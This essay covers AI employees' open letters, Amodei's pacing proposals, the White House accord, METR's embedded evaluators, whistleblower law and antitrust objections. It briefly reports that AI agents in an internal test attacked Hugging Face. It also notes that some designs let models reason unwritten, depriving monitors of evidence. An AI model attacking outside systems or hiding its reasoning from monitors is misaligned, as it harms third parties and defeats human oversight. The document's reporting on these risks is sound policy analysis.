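In June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, six of them anonymously. They argued that confidentiality agreements silenced the people who knew most about the risks, and that ordinary whistleblower protection was inadequate because it covers illegal acts, while many of these risks were not yet regulated.

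In the June 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", current and former employees of AI companies asked the companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, support open criticism, and not retaliate against staff who went public after other channels had failed. A few weeks earlier, journalists had revealed that departing OpenAI staff could lose their vested shares if they refused to sign a promise not to disparage the company, and OpenAI had then given up the practice.

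The thirteen people who signed the letter, several of whom had already left their jobs, could not threaten a laboratory's ability to operate, and the industry did not adopt the four commitments it called for. Legislators were more receptive. A 2025 California law provides for an anonymous internal reporting channel and bans some kinds of retaliation. It is hard to say how much the letter contributed, because lawmakers were already discussing whistleblower protections.

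### From a staff letter to a chief executive's proposal

Staff from competing AI companies together signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories on launch day, 28 July, according to Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and 1,224 a day later, according to Zvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

The letter could attract 1,224 signatories because its request was modest. Zvi, a blogger who follows AI closely and supported the letter, points out that they wanted the government to prepare ways of slowing down and did not call for a slower pace now. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes how much they disagreed. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. Joshua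 Achiam of OpenAI hoped the resulting rules would not become excessive. Signing the letter therefore did not mean that someone was ready to stop work.

John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and now works at its rival Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature on *Pacing the Frontier* that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Once a thousand researchers have read one another's names, they have less reason to think they are alone in this view, and their laboratories have more reason to trust each other.

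*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic responded warmly. OpenAI agreed that the industry might need to pace development and hoped to contribute to government-led work, and Anthropic was glad to see broad agreement. Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately reply. Agreeing required little of the companies at that stage, because the signatories had asked the government to act, not their employers.

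Jacob Coxon acted alone when he left Anthropic in September, but unlike Joseph Rotblat in 1944, he could explain his reasons publicly. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report, traces his decision partly to METR's findings on the Hugging Face attack and notes that Amodei and Altman endorsed pacing after he resigned. Amodei published his essay four days after the resignation, but he attributed his change of mind to the attack itself and to AI's growing role in building new AI, and he had signed the staff letter six weeks earlier. Coxon's clearest effect was to draw public attention, which may have made it harder for executives to stay quiet.

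### Amodei's plan and the replies

Amodei proposed three steps in September. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He did not propose halting training. He said a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

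Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he then said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Keeping them from the public would be a much weaker safeguard, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test.

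Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). President Trump rejected guardrails and said that AI needed only a strong and smart president, Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). Later that month, though, his government took a small step towards the third part of Amodei's plan by agreeing with China on a channel for reporting AI incidents.

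Thresholds matter among companies too. If Anthropic and OpenAI would each slow down only when every major rival did, one reluctant company could keep them all racing. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that the leading companies agree in advance on a capability level beyond which further progress would require extra safeguards. Inc. Russia reported in November that no binding agreement covered the whole industry.

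Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They told her that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some wanted to stop training new ones, while others thought researchers could solve the problem. Several feared that executives would put profit first. Anonymous sources can't establish how common these views are, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter.

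On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, asking Congress to make companies wait before they use a much more capable model to develop its successors. He suggested 60 to 90 days, with an exception for safety work. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day version of this wait. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the delay was not a response to any incident.

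The mathematician Olle Häggström thought a two-week wait was absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models follow once AI starts to improve itself, so six two-week waits would add 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Even that total assumes that a company cannot make up the lost time by working faster between waits.

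### What makes a promise bind

A laboratory that has promised to slow down may still be tempted to race in secret. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, racing earns a laboratory one point more than slowing, whatever its rival does. If a laboratory that races has a probability *q* of being caught by inspectors, and loses *F* points when caught, racing stops being worthwhile once the expected penalty, *qF*, is greater than 1. With a 50% chance of detection the penalty must exceed 2 points, and with a 10% chance it must exceed 10. If either the chance of detection or the penalty is zero, the temptation to race is unchanged.

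Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. They promised internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee to oversee them. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* describes it as a promise to "self-police". The accord may raise the chance of detecting a breach, but the only penalty is damage to a company's reputation, as it was for Google's weapons pledge.

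The accord could still help companies that want to slow down and are held back only by doubts about their rivals, provided that the auditors see enough to reassure everyone. Anthropic has gone further than any other signatory is known to have gone. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give a team from METR employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on its risks, incidents and practices, but it can remove narrowly defined kinds of information, and METR can publicly question the removals.

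Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's risk report, needs the company's permission to publish. Anthropic says evaluators should not own its shares, but it also chooses the evaluators, and one that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. Amodei's comparison with banking fails on this point, because bank supervisors work for a public authority and a bank that dislikes them cannot replace them.

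METR's staff also cannot see the internal design of Anthropic's models. The design is a valuable trade secret, but it may matter a great deal for safety. Some new designs let a model reason for longer without writing its thoughts down, which would deprive monitors of their best evidence about what it is doing. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi concludes that the laboratories are doing something good but have not given the full access they promised.

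### Protection for people who speak

Even evaluators who work in a company's offices depend on what employees tell them. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. While looking for the source of a leak about the company's model designs, security staff had asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with an outside researcher.

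In CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, OpenAI says the researchers it fired broke clear rules on sensitive information, and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. The researchers deny leaking anything and say they never received a written explanation. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to talk to an outsider about a proposal that companies jointly avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. Korbak had belonged to the team that helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack.

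OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Most colleagues cannot tell either, so the dismissals can discourage other staff whoever is right. In an open letter quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, the three wrote that such dismissals "are chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized". Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside parties or raise concerns. He wants companies to write clear rules for speaking to auditors.

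Whistleblowers have some legal protection under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which came into force in January 2026. From 2 August 2026, an older European Union directive on whistleblowers is also due to protect people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act.

| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| **Who has protection** | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the most serious safety risks | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants |
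| **What they can report** | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | A breach of the AI Act |
| **Whom they can tell** | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and people in the company with authority to act | The company's own channels or public authorities |
| **Going public** | Not covered | Covered in limited cases, such as an imminent danger to the public |

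A Californian act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The act's special whistleblower protection doesn't cover an engineer who trains models but has no safety duties, though an older Californian law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the authorities. The European rules cover more people, but they may not protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no rule.

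Neither law was written with embedded evaluators in mind. California's protects employees who report a problem to the attorney general or a manager, but an employee who tells METR depends mainly on the company's own promise of protection. Legislators could fix this by extending the legal protection to reports made to accredited evaluators.

### Who could stop a company

A law can add the penalty that the accord lacks. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei wants Congress to require frontier companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, not only before a release. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. Amodei argues that self-regulation is not enough because a single company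 that refuses to comply could endanger the public. He presents Anthropic's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

Critics were less favorable toward a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated privately. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, objects that only the Commerce Secretary could ask for an order to stop training, and only from one court in Washington. The government would have to prove an imminent risk and show that no milder measure would work. Each order would lapse after 45 days. The draft would also have stopped states from requiring companies to publish safety plans or report incidents.

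Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on these subjects, accepts that Anthropic had reason to fear giving broad powers to an administration hostile to it. He suggests also letting state attorneys general apply to the court, so that safety would not depend on one official. Anthropic said it would rewrite the part about state laws. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that companies should remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness.

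Wiblin also urged Anthropic's staff to object to the draft, because he thinks the company fears losing people who decide it has become one of the bad guys. Google's employees had the same bargaining power in 2018. However, a law would still bind Anthropic if it later changed its mind, whereas Google was able to drop its principles.

### Objections to joint action

One objection to AI companies' staff acting together is that nobody elected them. In 2018 Google's employees opposed a programme that an elected government wanted, and in 2023 OpenAI's employees overruled a board with a duty to the public. Their knowledge gives them a claim to be heard, but surveys suggest that they are more optimistic about AI and further to the left than the public, so they cannot simply speak for everyone. The objection is much weaker when staff disclose a danger or ask a government to act, as the signatories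 did in July, than when they decide a policy themselves. Voters and their representatives can still refuse a request or ignore a warning.

Rival developers who agree to slow down may also break competition law. American courts generally treat an agreement between competitors to restrict output as illegal in itself, and good motives are a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court did not accept that competition itself was dangerous.

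A shared safety test would be easier to defend than a shared delay, because companies could still compete to pass it. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. But legislation is slow, so he also wants companies to start setting voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A law requiring every frontier company to wait would avoid most of the legal difficulty, since a company that obeys the law is not conspiring with its rivals.

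Rules can protect established companies even when nobody intends it. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded a small AI video company, complains that only the largest laboratories can afford the lawyers and that they will write the rules to suit themselves. He also asks who would supervise the officials with the power to switch a model off. Amodei's proposal exempts smaller companies, but a challenger would lose the exemption just as it caught up. Unlike paperwork, a waiting period can hurt the leader most, because a 90-day wait gives a rival only three months behind time to draw level.

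Appeals for regulation may also serve the company that makes them. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, and a reputation for caution could help it attract customers, recruits and investors. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points to the tension between warning about a race and raising money to compete in it. Opponents of regulation also have interests. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, has called fears about AI a distraction, although he also said that laboratories should close if their models prove unsafe.

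Who would profit from a rule does not settle whether the rule is good. A better test of sincerity is whether a company supports the parts that would hurt it, so Amodei's support for liability and for stricter state laws counts in Anthropic's favour, while the high bar for stop orders in its draft bill counts against it. Other critics think even the stricter version is too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei opposes stopping development, partly because he thinks authoritarian states would then build superintelligent AI first.
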